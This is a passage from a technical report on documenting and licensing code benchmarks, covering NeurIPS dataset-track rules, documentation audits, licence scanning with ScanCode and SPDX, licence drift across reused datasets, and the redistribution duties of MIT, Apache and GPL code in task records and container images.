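In its 2026 hosting guidelines, NeurIPS warns that leaving out the responsible-AI answers may be grounds for rejection. The organisers may reject a paper without review if its Croissant file is invalid or reviewers cannot reach the data. They may also remove an accepted paper from the proceedings if its data are not public by the deadline for the final version. These penalties are all discretionary, and Vanschoren and colleagues promise only that the organisers will flag missing fields during review.

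According to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026), authors can keep a private held-out set, but they must describe it, and the public part should be the main contribution. The invented benchmark would meet these conditions. Authors whose file types Croissant cannot handle may leave out the structure layer but must still submit the rest of the metadata.

### Is a code benchmark a dataset or an environment?

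The hosting guidelines exempt a contribution that is "an executable environment/codebase rather than a static dataset". A code benchmark can be both, because its task records are data and its harness and container images are software. According to the more precise FAQ, the hosting and Croissant rules apply to submissions that introduce new data, and separate code rules apply to new code or tools.

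A new harness for existing tasks, such as Harbor's version of SWE-bench Verified, therefore needs no Croissant file, but its builders must make the code available and link to the public data. A benchmark with newly mined tasks, like SWE-bench or the invented one, falls under both sets of rules. Its builders must provide a Croissant file for the task records and release the harness, because the NeurIPS call for papers requires code release for benchmark suites and evaluation environments.

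It is unclear whether a benchmark needs a Croissant file if it exists only as a set of container images, with each issue and its tests packed inside. Its builders could reasonably call it an environment and omit the file, along with the compulsory licence and provenance fields. But the images contain whole snapshots of other people's projects, so users need those fields more than they would for a table of commit identifiers. Builders should therefore publish a Croissant record anyway. A table listing each image's repository, commit, licence and digest is enough for the record to describe.

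### What audits have found

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), which predates these rules, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from the literature and interviews. A benchmark could earn 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and at least two reviewers scored it independently before agreeing on a result. Documentation averaged 10.1 points, while implementation, which covers access to code and data, averaged only 6.1. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing the published results, and another four had a script that reproduced only part of them. Almost none had standardised metadata. All criteria have equal weight, so a badge showing that the latest software build succeeded counts as much as releasing the evaluation code.

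Hutiri and colleagues wrote 143 questions about the documentation of speech and video training and test data, such as whether it mentions that the people recorded gave consent, and applied them to 114 datasets that include human voices. For the published analysis they grouped the questions into categories and counted a category as covered if the documentation addressed any one question in it. Even so, ownership, licensing and attribution was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets covered, and naming a licence was enough to cover it. Very few datasets came with a process for removing records, numbering versions or retiring the dataset. Documentation of scraped datasets hardly mentioned the other ethical topics, while makers who recruited contributors were more likely to discuss them. Builders of code benchmarks also collect in bulk from a website, usually without contacting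 the people whose work they take, although a software licence differs from consent to a voice recording.

The most recent audit, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, October 2026), covers 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. Two annotators independently read the papers, dataset cards and repositories and scored each resource from 0 to 2 on six topics. A score of 1 meant that the documentation mentioned the topic, and 2 meant that readers could inspect it, for example in a metadata field or a scoring rule. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of resources.

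| Topic | Mentioned (of 16) | Open to inspection (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the content | 16 | 16 |
| Whom or what setting the scores should inform | 16 | 0 |
| Who labelled the data | 9 | 0 |
| How scoring treats valid alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Source metadata, such as web domains | 6 | 5 |
| Conventions for spelling, dates and units | 4 | 1 |

The zero in the second row partly reflects the scoring scheme, because it is hard to say what an inspectable record of an intended audience would look like. The low figures for labelling and source metadata are stronger evidence of poor documentation, since both are easy to record in a table.

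None of these audits focuses on code. Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *SIEVE*, which compares the documentation of five code datasets. Only CodeSearchNet's documentation clearly covered the licences of its code, and The Stack v2's did so in part. None stated whether the dataset's links to source repositories still worked, though this does not apply to HumanEval, whose tasks are handwritten. *SIEVE* also reports interviews with 15 software-engineering researchers and three AI engineers, who said they rarely detect licensing problems directly and usually learn of them from colleagues, talks or reviewers.

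Dataset papers are also uneven in what they report. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for 30 Croissant fields in 602 papers, and people checked its answers for 102 of them. On average, the papers contained information for 19.2 fields. More than 90% discussed intended uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period, which readers of a code benchmark need when checking for contamination.

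### Whether the answers are true

All of these audits measure documentation, which can be complete and still wrong. Hutiri and colleagues state that a "yes" in their scheme confirms only that the information is present, and that an auditor is needed to judge the dataset itself. The checks at NeurIPS have the same limit. The online validator tests whether the Croissant file is well formed and sufficiently complete and whether the data load. Of the 155 reviewers who answered the 2025 survey, 11% had not looked at the datasets directly and had relied on the papers. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, conclude that such requirements risk becoming a formality, because authors can answer vaguely and reviewers often lack the time or tools to interpret the answers.

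The criticism is sound, as two cases show. DDBench incorrectly states that all its projects have permissive licences. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with a public scoring program, has a different problem, which an accurate description of its scoring would not have prevented. When Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers with another valid spelling, date or time format, the share that the program accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 36 to 92 percentage points, but even the low end is a large error.

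However, the criticism is weaker for facts that outsiders can look up. Anyone can fetch a commit and open its licence file, or run a reference patch and compare the verdict with the one in the record. Readers can find the mistake in DDBench only because its builders published the list of projects and licences. Documentation for code benchmarks is easier to check than documentation for photograph collections, since much of it concerns public files and repeatable test runs. Entries on biases, social impact and suitable uses are harder to test, and these make up much of what NeurIPS added in 2026.

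### Extraction, quality scores and certificates

Researchers have proposed three kinds of remedy. The simplest is to have a language model fill in the metadata from the paper. Arda and colleagues tested 24 such systems on 88 papers, using an automatic score from 0 to 1 that combines fixed rules for the core fields with a language model's judgement of the longer ones. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709. Four designs that split the work into several steps all scored lower with the same model. The single pass left empty 2.4% of the responsible-AI fields that the papers documented, compared with 10.9% to 14.8% for the multi-step designs. Newer models may do better, but the test treats whatever the paper states as correct, so a system that faithfully copied a wrong licence would get full marks. Extraction saves authors work and reveals gaps, but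 it cannot show that an entry is true.

DataRubrics, proposed by Winata and colleagues, rates datasets on ten dimensions, including data sources, annotators, novelty, quality assurance and available code. The rater, whether a person or a language model, must give a reason for each label and cite the relevant passage in the paper. In the main test, experts applied the scheme to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track between 2022 and 2024, and a second expert checked each set of labels. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the checked labels with the help of a language model, 26% were still wrong, often because people had overlooked details or mistaken human-written annotations for machine-generated ones. Accepted and rejected papers also scored about the same on whether they described their annotation guidelines. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the conference's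 policy works even for rejected papers, but it could equally mean that this measure is a poor indicator of quality. A more basic limit is that raters judge the paper without opening the data.

Mbodji and colleagues propose certificates for code datasets that would test the data directly, with checks such as whether a project builds, whether a link leads to the right commit and whether a licence is present and compatible. Volunteers would run a fixed version of each check on randomly chosen items, and others would repeat the runs. A public ledger would record the results. A "Confidence Card" would then give an interval for the share of faulty items that stays valid however often people look at the results and whenever testing stops. The dataset would count as clean on a property if the upper limit of the interval is below an agreed tolerance.

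The upper limit after *t* checks is the rate *u*, above the observed rate *p*, at which

t × [p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − u))] = ln(2 log₂(2t) / δ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. The worked example has 7 failures in 2,500 checks, a rate of 0.28%, with δ at 5% and a tolerance of 0.5%. It gives an upper limit of 0.48% and declares the dataset clean. But the formula does not produce that number. The right-hand side comes to about 6.2, while at *u* = 0.48% the left-hand side is only about 1.2. The two sides meet near 0.83%, so the card should read "pending". At the same failure rate, the volunteers would need roughly 11,000 checks to certify the dataset. The slip is in an illustration and does not undermine the method, but it shows how much checking a strict tolerance demands. Mbodji and colleagues have not yet run a pilot.

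Sampling of this kind suits training collections with millions of files, but a benchmark is small enough to check completely. The builders of the invented benchmark can confirm for all 280 tasks that the commit exists, the licence file matches the record and the reference patch passes. They can publish the logs with the release, and outsiders could then repeat the checks on the public tasks.

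## Tracing where the code came from and which licence covers it

The quickest way to fill in the licence column of a task record is to copy the label from the project's GitHub page. That label is a program's reading of one file as it stands today. A benchmark needs the licence of every file it redistributes, as of the commit the file came from. Finding this out takes five steps:

1. Record the repository and the commit under identifiers that will not change.
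2. Save the licence files as they stood at that commit.
3. Scan every file for licence texts, notices and copyright lines.
4. Compare the results with the label on the hosting site.
5. Resolve each disagreement by hand and write down the reason.

A script can do the first four. The last takes most of the working time because someone has to read files and project histories.

### The commit and its licence files

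Git, the program most projects use to keep their history, computes a commit's identifier from the files and the history before it. The full 40-character identifier therefore always refers to the same code, but it does not show where to find it. Because owners can rename or transfer a repository, the record should include its address, the location of the mirror, and GitHub's internal number for the repository, which stays the same when the name changes. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) publish the address, commit and snapshot date of all 282 source projects in *Launder-Bench*, which tests whether software can trace a rewritten program back to its original. For a fork, a copy of a project that someone develops separately, the record should also name the parent project, since most of the code came from there.

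Each task needs two commits, the base commit and the merge commit, because the developers added the reference patch and the hidden tests with the merge. If the project changed its licence between the two, the base snapshot and the fix may fall under different terms. This is probably rare, but a script can check for it quickly.

At both commits the builders save the main licence file (usually `LICENSE` or `COPYING`), any `NOTICE` or `AUTHORS` file, the licence paragraph in the README, and the metadata file that lists the licence for PyPI. The command `git show <commit>:LICENSE` prints the licence file as it was at that commit, whereas downloading it from the project's page gives the current version. Copyright lines and commit histories contain names and email addresses, so the saved material may count as personal data.

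The 280 tasks in the invented benchmark have 560 commits in total. When the builders compare checksums, they find only 13 different main licence texts, which one person can read in an afternoon. Nine of the 11 repositories never changed their text, and the other two changed only the year in the copyright line.

### How a scanner recognises a licence

ScanCode, a free scanner, lists the files in a project, unpacks archives and extracts text from binary files. It then compares the words in each file with an index of known licence wordings. According to ScanCode's *FAQs*, the index holds about 2,100 full licence texts and 32,000 shorter notices and mentions. AboutCode, the project behind the scanner, listed 2,470 recognised licences in January 2026. The index needs to be large because developers state the same licence in many ways. The Linux kernel once contained about 800 different ways of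 stating that a file was under the GPL, according to *Free and Open Source Software License Compliance* (Ombredanne, 2020).

The sample results in ScanCode's *License detection updates* show three kinds of match:

- **Whole text.** The scanner computes a checksum of the text and looks for an identical one in the index.
- **Exact phrase.** The scanner searches the file for all known notices in a single pass, using a method called an Aho-Corasick automaton.
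- **Approximate sequence.** The scanner lines up the words with the most similar known text, much as a program compares two versions of a document, and tolerates small changes.

For each match, ScanCode reports the line numbers, the number of matching words, the coverage (how much of the known text it found) and a score up to 100. In one sample result, it found an Eclipse Public License notice on lines 12 to 25 by approximate matching, with 150 matching words and 99.34% coverage. A Go library documented on pkg.go.dev uses only exact methods and passes 1,535 of 1,786 ScanCode test cases (86%), which gives an idea of how much the approximate stage adds.

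ScanCode also follows references between files. If a source file contains only "See COPYING for details" and `COPYING` contains the Apache licence, ScanCode reports Apache-2.0 for the source file. It lists weaker evidence separately as "clues".

A ScanCode score of 100 means that the words match, but the licence may still be uncertain. For the sentence "Licensed under the GPL", ScanCode reports `GPL-1.0-or-later` with a score of 100. This reading is defensible, since the GPL lets recipients choose any version when the author names none. But the author may have meant version 3 and put a copy of it in the next folder. FOSSology, another free scanner, may return only "GPL" or "BSD" in such cases, which is less convenient but makes it clear that a person still has to decide.

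Shah, Selman and Abualhaol (2026) examined 334 open-source cybersecurity projects and found that 39% of 151,187 files had neither a licence nor a copyright notice for a scanner to find. They posted the study in September 2026 but chose the projects from lists dating from 2012 and 2015, so it describes older code. A file without a notice normally falls under the project's main licence, unless someone copied it from elsewhere.

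Finding copied files requires a different technique, which Ombredanne calls matching. A matching tool compares the code itself, usually through checksums or short fingerprints, with an index of published code. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, offers lookup by checksum. Popular files turn up in thousands of projects, so matching produces many false leads that an expert must review. Ombredanne therefore advises starting with a scan. He maintains ScanCode, so he has an interest in recommending scans, but the advice suits a small benchmark. Builders can scan everything, then match only the files that lack notices and sit where copied code tends to collect, such as folders named `vendor` or `third_party`.

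Matching also fails on thoroughly rewritten code. Hu and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite whole projects and then tested whether existing tools could match each rewrite to its source. The best tool that could handle the full set scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The container images need a separate scan, because a scan of the repository misses the operating system and libraries inside them. Ombredanne notes that an application in a container image may routinely include more than 10,000 packages, each with its own origin and licence.

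### What an SPDX identifier establishes

An SPDX identifier makes clear which licence text someone means. `GPL-2.0-only` and `GPL-2.0-or-later` refer to the same text but give the user different choices, and "GPL" alone identifies neither the text nor the choices. Identifiers can be combined. `MIT AND Apache-2.0` means both licences apply, and `MIT OR Apache-2.0` means the user may pick one. For a licence that is not on the SPDX list, a scanner or a builder can make up a name that starts with `LicenseRef-`, and the licence text should accompany it.

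The licence identifier does not prove that the person who chose it owned the code, that it covers every file, or that it applied at the commit in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues describe it as "a declared license, not a check of every file".

Some projects put a line such as `SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT` at the top of each source file. This is better evidence than a label for the whole repository, because it applies to one file and appears in the snapshot. It can still be wrong, for example when a maintainer uses a script to add the same line to every file, including those that came from other projects.

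### Comparing the scan with the site's label

GitHub labels a project's licence using a tool called licensee, which looks for the known licence most similar to the project's licence file. Hu and colleagues published the raw result for each of the 1,510 repositories in Launder-Bench, made up of 282 source projects and 1,228 others that serve mainly as comparisons.

| GitHub licence metadata | Source projects | All repositories |
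|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | 120 | 389 |
| MIT | 50 | 410 |
| BSD | 21 | 51 |
| GPL, AGPL or LGPL | 27 | 131 |
| Other SPDX identifier | 5 | 25 |
| `NOASSERTION` | 36 | 127 |
| No licence field or no metadata | 23 | 377 |
| Total | 282 | 1,510 |

Only 1,006 of the 1,510 repositories, or 67%, have a recognised identifier. For 127, the value is `NOASSERTION`, which normally means GitHub found a licence file but could not match it to a known licence. The file may contain a custom licence, two licences, or a standard one with an extra paragraph. Reading the file usually settles such cases.

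The 377 repositories in the last row are harder to interpret because some have no licence, others may state one only in the README, and others have missing metadata. Such repositories make up 8% of the source projects, many of which are well known, and 29% of the other repositories. Builders who look beyond famous projects for fresh tasks should therefore expect to resolve far more of these cases.

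Even the 1,006 identifiers are only a starting point, because Hu and colleagues warn that the metadata may be more recent than the commits they used. In a study of 4,892 popular packages reported by Ombredanne, about 75% declared a main licence, but fewer than 15% had one consistent with the notices in their files. Packages with no notices in their files presumably fail this test too, so the figure does not mean that 85% contain conflicting licences. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites more direct evidence from a study of GitHub projects, about half of which had a main licence that did not reflect all the licences inside.

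A commercial compliance tool may miss a licensing problem. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 papers on licence management and the public documentation of 12 leading products. Most of the products identify the components in a project and look up their licences in a database. Only one vendor, Black Duck, claimed to also scan for licences embedded in the software itself. A clean report from the others may therefore mean only that the database had no entry for the problem.

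### Copied files and changed licences

Jahanshahi and colleagues measured how often projects copy code directly from one another. They used World of Code, a research database that covers most public open-source code, to find identical file versions in different projects. They treated the project that committed a version first as its origin. They then compared the licences of the two projects and rated each pair by its risk of breaching the origin's terms.

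About 212 million pairs of projects shared at least ten files. The licence comparison found no issue in 48% of these pairs, but 39%, or 82 million, were classed as high risk. In 35 million of the high-risk pairs, neither project had a licence. Where a project had several licences, these figures use the least risky combination.

The 39% measures risk, and the number of actual breaches could be much lower. Jahanshahi and colleagues looked only for files with "license" in their path, so a project that states its licence in the README counts as unlicensed. They also used each project's most recent licence, as of March 2024, even if the copying happened years earlier. The first project to commit a file is not always its original source.

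In a sample of 57,341 high-risk pairs, only 2.43% had a declared dependency between the two projects, meaning that one formally listed the other as a package it needs. Benchmark builders who check only a project's list of required packages will therefore miss almost all of the copied code.

Shah and colleagues looked for GPL code inside projects under permissive licences. Of the 61 permissive projects in their sample, four (7%) contained GPL files or whole GPL packages. The sample is very small, and the count is a minimum because they confirmed a case only if the file itself mentioned the GPL. They suspected GPL code without such a mention in two more projects.

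A second kind of error comes from licences that projects add late. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that the projects in their sample adopted a licence 133 days after their first commit on average. The median was zero days, so at least half had one from the start, but one in twenty waited 751 days or more. A task from a project's early history can therefore have a snapshot with no licence file, although the project's page now shows "MIT". The benchmark's builders should then check whether the owners stated that the licence covers earlier versions and, if not, ask them whether it does.

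Projects also change licences. In August 2023 HashiCorp, the company behind Consul, announced that it would release future versions under the Business Source License instead of MPL-2.0. A benchmark with Consul tasks from before and after that change needs two licence entries for the repository, because the current licence label is wrong for the older tasks.

### Labels that change when someone re-uploads a dataset

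Builders who take tasks from an existing benchmark instead of mining their own also run the risk that its licence label is missing or wrong, because whoever uploads a dataset to a hosting site chooses the label. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of this problem, traced 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models, from 44 popular collections, back to their creators. It compared the licences it found with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the datasets had no licence listed. After checking by hand, the study could not find one for 31%.

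They also report that labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, but these shares include restricted datasets that had no label at all. Mahari and colleagues classed 432 datasets as limited to non-commercial or academic use. The published counts show that the label allowed commercial use for 122 of these on Hugging Face, 58 on GitHub and 7 on Papers with Code.

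Mahari and colleagues found that contributors had often mistaken the licence of a project's code for the licence of its data. With code benchmarks, people are likely to make the opposite mistake and take the dataset's licence to cover the code in it. A benchmark's main licence label often covers only the builders' own work, as the Creative Commons licence does in the invented benchmark. Someone who uploads a modified copy and repeats that label will seem to have placed 11 projects' code under Creative Commons terms.

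Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences along a longer chain, from datasets to models to the code that uses them. They collected metadata for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and found 136,375 GitHub repositories whose Python code calls one of the more popular models. They identified the repositories' licences with ScanCode, because GitHub's interface returns only one licence per project. A program checked at each link whether the later licence was compatible with the earlier one. The table compares the results under their own rules with those under the rules behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant.

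| Link | Links checked | Violations, own rules | Violations, EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Model to repository | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| Dataset to repository | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% |

Jewitt and colleagues call this loss of conditions "license drift" and give most prominence to the 35.5%. That figure is the least secure of the three, since it falls to 3.2% under the EU rules. The difference comes mainly from licences written for machine-learning models, which the EU rules do not cover. In 85% of the violations at this step, a repository under a permissive licence used a model under one of these licences. Jewitt and colleagues reason that many of these licences require anyone who builds on the model to pass on the original terms. However, they established only that a repository's code calls the model, and a program that downloads the model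 when it runs does not necessarily distribute a copy.

The figures for the step from dataset to model are closer together, at 17.5% and 12.1%, so that finding depends less on the choice of rules. The most common conflict, at 37% of the total, was between a share-alike licence on the dataset (one that requires adaptations to keep the same terms) and a permissive licence on the model. Whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data is disputed, but a modified copy of a benchmark is a much clearer case.

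Builders who reuse tasks should therefore repeat the procedure at the source, using the repository and commit in each task record, and ignore the licence label on the copy. If the record lacks the commit, they can often recover it from the pull request number.

### Resolving conflicts by hand

When the scan and the label disagree, the more specific evidence should normally take precedence. A notice in the file is the most specific, followed by a licence file in the same folder, the repository's main licence file, the package metadata and finally the site's label. This order can give the wrong answer, for instance when a file keeps an old header after all its authors have agreed to a new licence, so someone should also read the file's history.

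Mahari and colleagues followed two rules worth adopting. They accepted a Hugging Face label only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it, and they looked for a licence that referred explicitly to the data. They also classed a dataset with several licences by the strictest one. This is a cautious way to filter tasks, but it is too strict where the owner offers a choice of licences. For example, a file under `MIT OR GPL-2.0-only` can be used under the MIT licence alone.

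For each licence conflict, the builders should record the file, the competing licences, the decision (or "unresolved"), the evidence and the date. AboutCode points out that the single licence expression ScanCode builds for a whole project may not appear verbatim anywhere in the code. The file-level results are therefore better evidence to keep than this summary.

### One GPL file in an MIT repository

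GitHub labels one of the repositories in the invented benchmark as MIT, which matches its main licence file. The repository supplies 40 tasks, and the scan finds a 640-line file with a `GPL-3.0-or-later` notice in 30 of the 40 snapshots. The developers replaced that file in 2023, so it is missing from the ten most recent snapshots, and a scan of the project's current version would not have found it.

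The builders first check that the conflict is real. The commit that added the file names the project it came from, the text is identical to the original, and that project has always used the GPL. They find no sign that its author gave separate permission. The MIT label therefore never covered this file.

All 30 tasks are in the public split, where the baseline system solved 102 of 200 tasks. In two of the 30, the reference patch changes the GPL file, and in four more, the tests stop working without that file. The builders have five options.

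| Option | Public tasks left | Baseline score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the file and declare it | 200 | 51.0% | 30 more tasks contain copyleft code |
| Delete the file from the images | 194 | 50.5% | 24 snapshots no longer match their commits |
| Drop the 30 tasks | 170 | 49.4% | The public split loses 15% of its tasks |
| Publish only commits and build scripts for the 30 tasks | 200 | 51.0% in the builders' own images | Users must rebuild the images and may get different verdicts |
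| Ask the file's author for permission | 200 if the author agrees | 51.0% | A delay, and possibly no answer |

Deleting the file is the most laborious option. The images normally include the project's Git history, which would still contain the file, so the builders would have to remove the history as well. The system under test could then no longer consult earlier commits. The score of 50.5% (98 of 194) also holds only if no verdict changes on the 24 altered tasks, so the builders would have to rerun them all.

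Publishing only commit hashes and build scripts avoids distributing the file, but the builders would also have to withhold the two reference patches that quote it. This works only as long as the project keeps the old commits online.

The first option is the most sensible for this benchmark because it already contains 45 tasks from GPL repositories, so its users have to deal with the GPL anyway. The terms of the GPL determine whether the file puts conditions on the rest of an image. For a benchmark that promised only permissive code, dropping the 30 tasks would be better, because a single exception would make the promise false.

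The builders enter `MIT AND GPL-3.0-or-later` in the licence column for the 30 tasks, name the file in each record, and add the new identifier to the licence list in the Croissant file. The datasheet's counts of 210 permissive, 45 GPL and 25 custom tasks remain correct because they are based on each repository's main licence. But a company that avoids copyleft code can use at most 205 tasks, not the 235 permissive and custom tasks in the datasheet's counts.

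## Publishing other people's code in a benchmark under its licences

With a licence entry for every task, the builders can work out what they may publish and on what terms. Nearly all the conditions in MIT, BSD, Apache-2.0 and the GPL concern copies that someone passes on, so a group that only runs a benchmark on its own machines has little to do. Publishing one can involve five acts that bring the conditions into play:

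- posting patches and tests in the task records
- posting snapshots or mirrors of whole repositories
- distributing container images
- rewriting issue text or editing tests
- putting one licence on the whole collection

### What the licence texts require

The MIT licence's only condition is that its copyright line and permission text appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The three-clause BSD licence requires source copies to keep the copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer, and compiled copies to reproduce them in the documentation or other accompanying material. It also forbids using the copyright holders' names to promote a derived product without written permission. A benchmark can state that its tasks come from Django, but its advertising shouldn't suggest that Django's developers endorse it.

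Under Apache-2.0, anyone who redistributes the code must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, and mark changed files prominently. If the project has a `NOTICE` file, any derived work must also include the attribution notices from that file.

Versions 2 and 3 of the GPL have similar rules for source code. Copies must include the licence text, the copyright notices and the warranty disclaimer. Modified versions must also include a dated notice of the change, and the whole modified work must stay under the GPL. Anyone who distributes a compiled program must also supply its source code or a way to get it. Nobody who distributes the code may further restrict recipients' rights under the licence.

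| Act | MIT and BSD | Apache-2.0 | GPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting patches and tests | Add copyright line and licence text | Add licence text, existing notices and any `NOTICE` contents | Add licence text and notices; the patch stays under the GPL |
| Posting a full snapshot | Keep the licence files | Keep the licence, `NOTICE` and file headers | Keep the licence files and file headers |
| Distributing an image | Include notices for compiled code too | Same as for a snapshot | Also provide source for compiled programs |
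| Editing tests | No extra duty | Mark the changed files | Mark and date the changes; keep the result under the GPL |
| One licence on the collection | Covers only the builders' own work | Covers only the builders' own work | Must not restrict the GPL parts |

Courts enforce such conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a US court treated an open-source licence's terms as enforceable copyright conditions, and a 2024 case in which the Paris Court of Appeal awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GPL. Builders can usually repair an honest mistake. Under GPL-3.0, anyone who corrects a first breach within 30 days of being notified keeps the licence. GPL-2.0 has no such period, and a breach ends the licensee's rights automatically.

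### Patches, snapshots and images

A patch copies part of a program. It normally includes a few unchanged lines around each change, so even a patch that only adds code repeats some of the old code. It usually lacks the licence header, which sits at the top of the file, far from the changed lines, so the benchmark's builders must supply the notices separately.

The MIT text does not define a "substantial portion", and it is debatable whether the typical 15-line patch in SWE-bench counts as one. It is much harder to argue that the patches in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) are too small to count. The benchmark has 170 refactoring tasks, which restructure code without changing what it does, and its reference patches average 262 lines across 11.5 files, excluding tests. One task from PlantUML, a diagram tool under GPL-3.0, changes 1,629 lines in 94 files. For either benchmark,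 adding a text file with the licence is easier than arguing about the threshold.

A full snapshot is easier to publish correctly because the project's licence files come with it. The main risk is that builders delete these files when they trim the snapshot to save space or hide hints. They should keep `LICENSE`, `NOTICE`, `AUTHORS` and the file headers whatever else they remove.

A Linux container image normally contains compiled GNU tools such as the Bash shell, so a benchmark that ships one distributes GPL programs even if all its tasks come from MIT-licensed projects. GPL-3.0 lets a publisher rely on someone else's server for the source code, provided that clear directions appear next to the image and the source stays available for as long as the licence requires. GPL-2.0 is less explicit about this, but it accepts source offered from the same place as the program, or a written offer valid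 for at least three years. A sensible minimum is a list of the installed packages with exact versions and source addresses, and cautious builders will also keep copies of the source packages.

Environments for tasks in compiled languages may also contain binaries. Shi and colleagues include LMMS, a music program under GPL-2.0, and their environments contain the project's code with its dependencies installed. The source of LMMS is therefore in the same image as any compiled version of it, but the source of prebuilt libraries may not be.

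Issue text is usually not part of the software, so the project's licence may not cover it, and the website's terms matter more. But an issue that quotes the project's code does copy licensed material. Shi and colleagues started from commits that lacked suitable descriptions and had experts write new ones with help from language models, which avoids copying users' prose. They also removed tests that were too narrow or too broad. If an edited test file comes from a GPL project, the published version needs a dated change notice.

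### A collection or a derived work

Under both GPL-2.0 and GPL-3.0, a GPL task does not bring the rest of a benchmark under the GPL if the other tasks merely sit beside it. GPL-2.0 calls this "mere aggregation". GPL-3.0 uses the term "aggregate" for a collection of separate and independent works that are not extensions of the GPL program and do not combine with it into a larger one. A folder of GPL tasks next to a folder of MIT tasks fits both descriptions, so the MIT tasks stay under MIT.

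Under GPL-3.0, a collection counts as an aggregate only if its own copyright does not limit users' rights beyond what the individual works permit. A "research use only" licence on the whole benchmark would conflict with this, because the GPL allows commercial use. Benchmark builders can put such a licence on their own issue descriptions and metadata, and state that it does not cover the source projects' code.

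The line between a collection and a derived work is less clear when builders write new material for a GPL project:

- **Reference patches** are modifications of the program, so they clearly stay under the GPL.
- **A harness** that starts the tests from the command line and reads the log is normally a separate program.
- **New tests** that import a GPL library and call its functions are disputed. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, looks at how closely two pieces of code work together, and regards calls within one running program as a sign of a single work. The opposing view is that calling a function copies nothing that copyright protects.
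- **Patches written by AI systems** contain parts of the original code and changes to it. Builders who publish these patches with their results are publishing modified GPL code, and should add the same notices as for the reference patches.

Apache-2.0 avoids most of the dispute because its definition of a derivative work excludes works that "merely link" to the original's interfaces. For GPL projects, the simplest solution is to publish newly written tests under the project's own version of the GPL. This makes the legal question irrelevant, and the builders lose little because they own the tests.

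### What builders have done

Benchmark papers commonly include a table of licences and a statement that the use is permitted. Jimenez and colleagues write in their ethics statement that SWE-bench comes entirely from public repositories whose licences permit software use, and that their contributions comply with those licences. Their development set has 225 further tasks for tuning systems, of which 119 (53%) come from two projects whose licence the table lists only as "Custom", and another 31 come from a project under LGPL-2.1. The statement may be correct, but readers would have to read the custom licences to confirm it for those projects.

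The documented format of a SWE-bench task record has 14 fields. Two of them, the reference patch and the test patch, contain copied code, but no field is set aside for copyright lines or licence text. Someone who downloads only the task file therefore gets code from 12 projects without the accompanying notices, unless a patch happens to include one. The repository mirrors contain the notices because they keep the complete files and history. Adding a file of these notices to the dataset would fix the problem.

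*DDBench*, the benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, publishes full, unedited snapshots, so the licence files in the repositories are included. For three projects with a choice of licences, its builders rely on the Apache-2.0 option, which is sound if the owner really offers a choice. The licensing is more difficult for the 17 of 60 tasks from Dragonfly and Consul, because their Business Source License allows redistribution but requires every copy of the code to display the licence conspicuously. Each owner can add further permissions, so users need the licence text for each project and version.

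Shi and colleagues accepted any repository with an approved open-source licence, including copyleft licences, and at least ten of their 70 repositories are under the GPL, LGPL or AGPL. The AGPL adds a duty for people who modify a program and let others use it over a network. Running tests inside a closed container does not trigger this duty. The mix is legitimate, but three of the seven tasks they present as representative come from copyleft projects, so a company that excludes such code would lose some of the largest code changes.

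*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit policy. It combines 13 public sources of Skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents, to test whether software can detect malicious ones. Under this policy, a permissive licence on the benchmark never replaces a source's stricter terms, and public access to a repository does not count as permission to redistribute it. When full packages can't be republished, the benchmark provides either an adapter that helps users obtain the originals or only metadata and hashes, which let users check that they have the same files.

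The policy covers only material beyond the main instruction text of each Skill. Wang and colleagues publish that text for all 9,740 items, with five edited to remove passwords or similar secrets. The withheld packages come from four sources, which supply at least 6,917 of the 7,539 distinct malicious items collected before the final filtering. Two of the sources have Creative Commons licences, which permit sharing under conditions such as attribution. A third allows only academic research, and the fourth, AgentTrap, has no stated terms. Publishing AgentTrap's text while withholding its packages is hard to reconcile with the policy, since there is no permission to share either.

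### The permissive-washing audit

Nobody has run a comparable check across code benchmarks, but Jewitt and colleagues ran one on training datasets and models in February 2026. They use the term "permissive washing" for labelling something as permissively licensed without supplying the documents that make the label usable. Starting from 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, they kept those with at least one "like", traced them to their declared training datasets, and searched GitHub for Python programs that load the models. This produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

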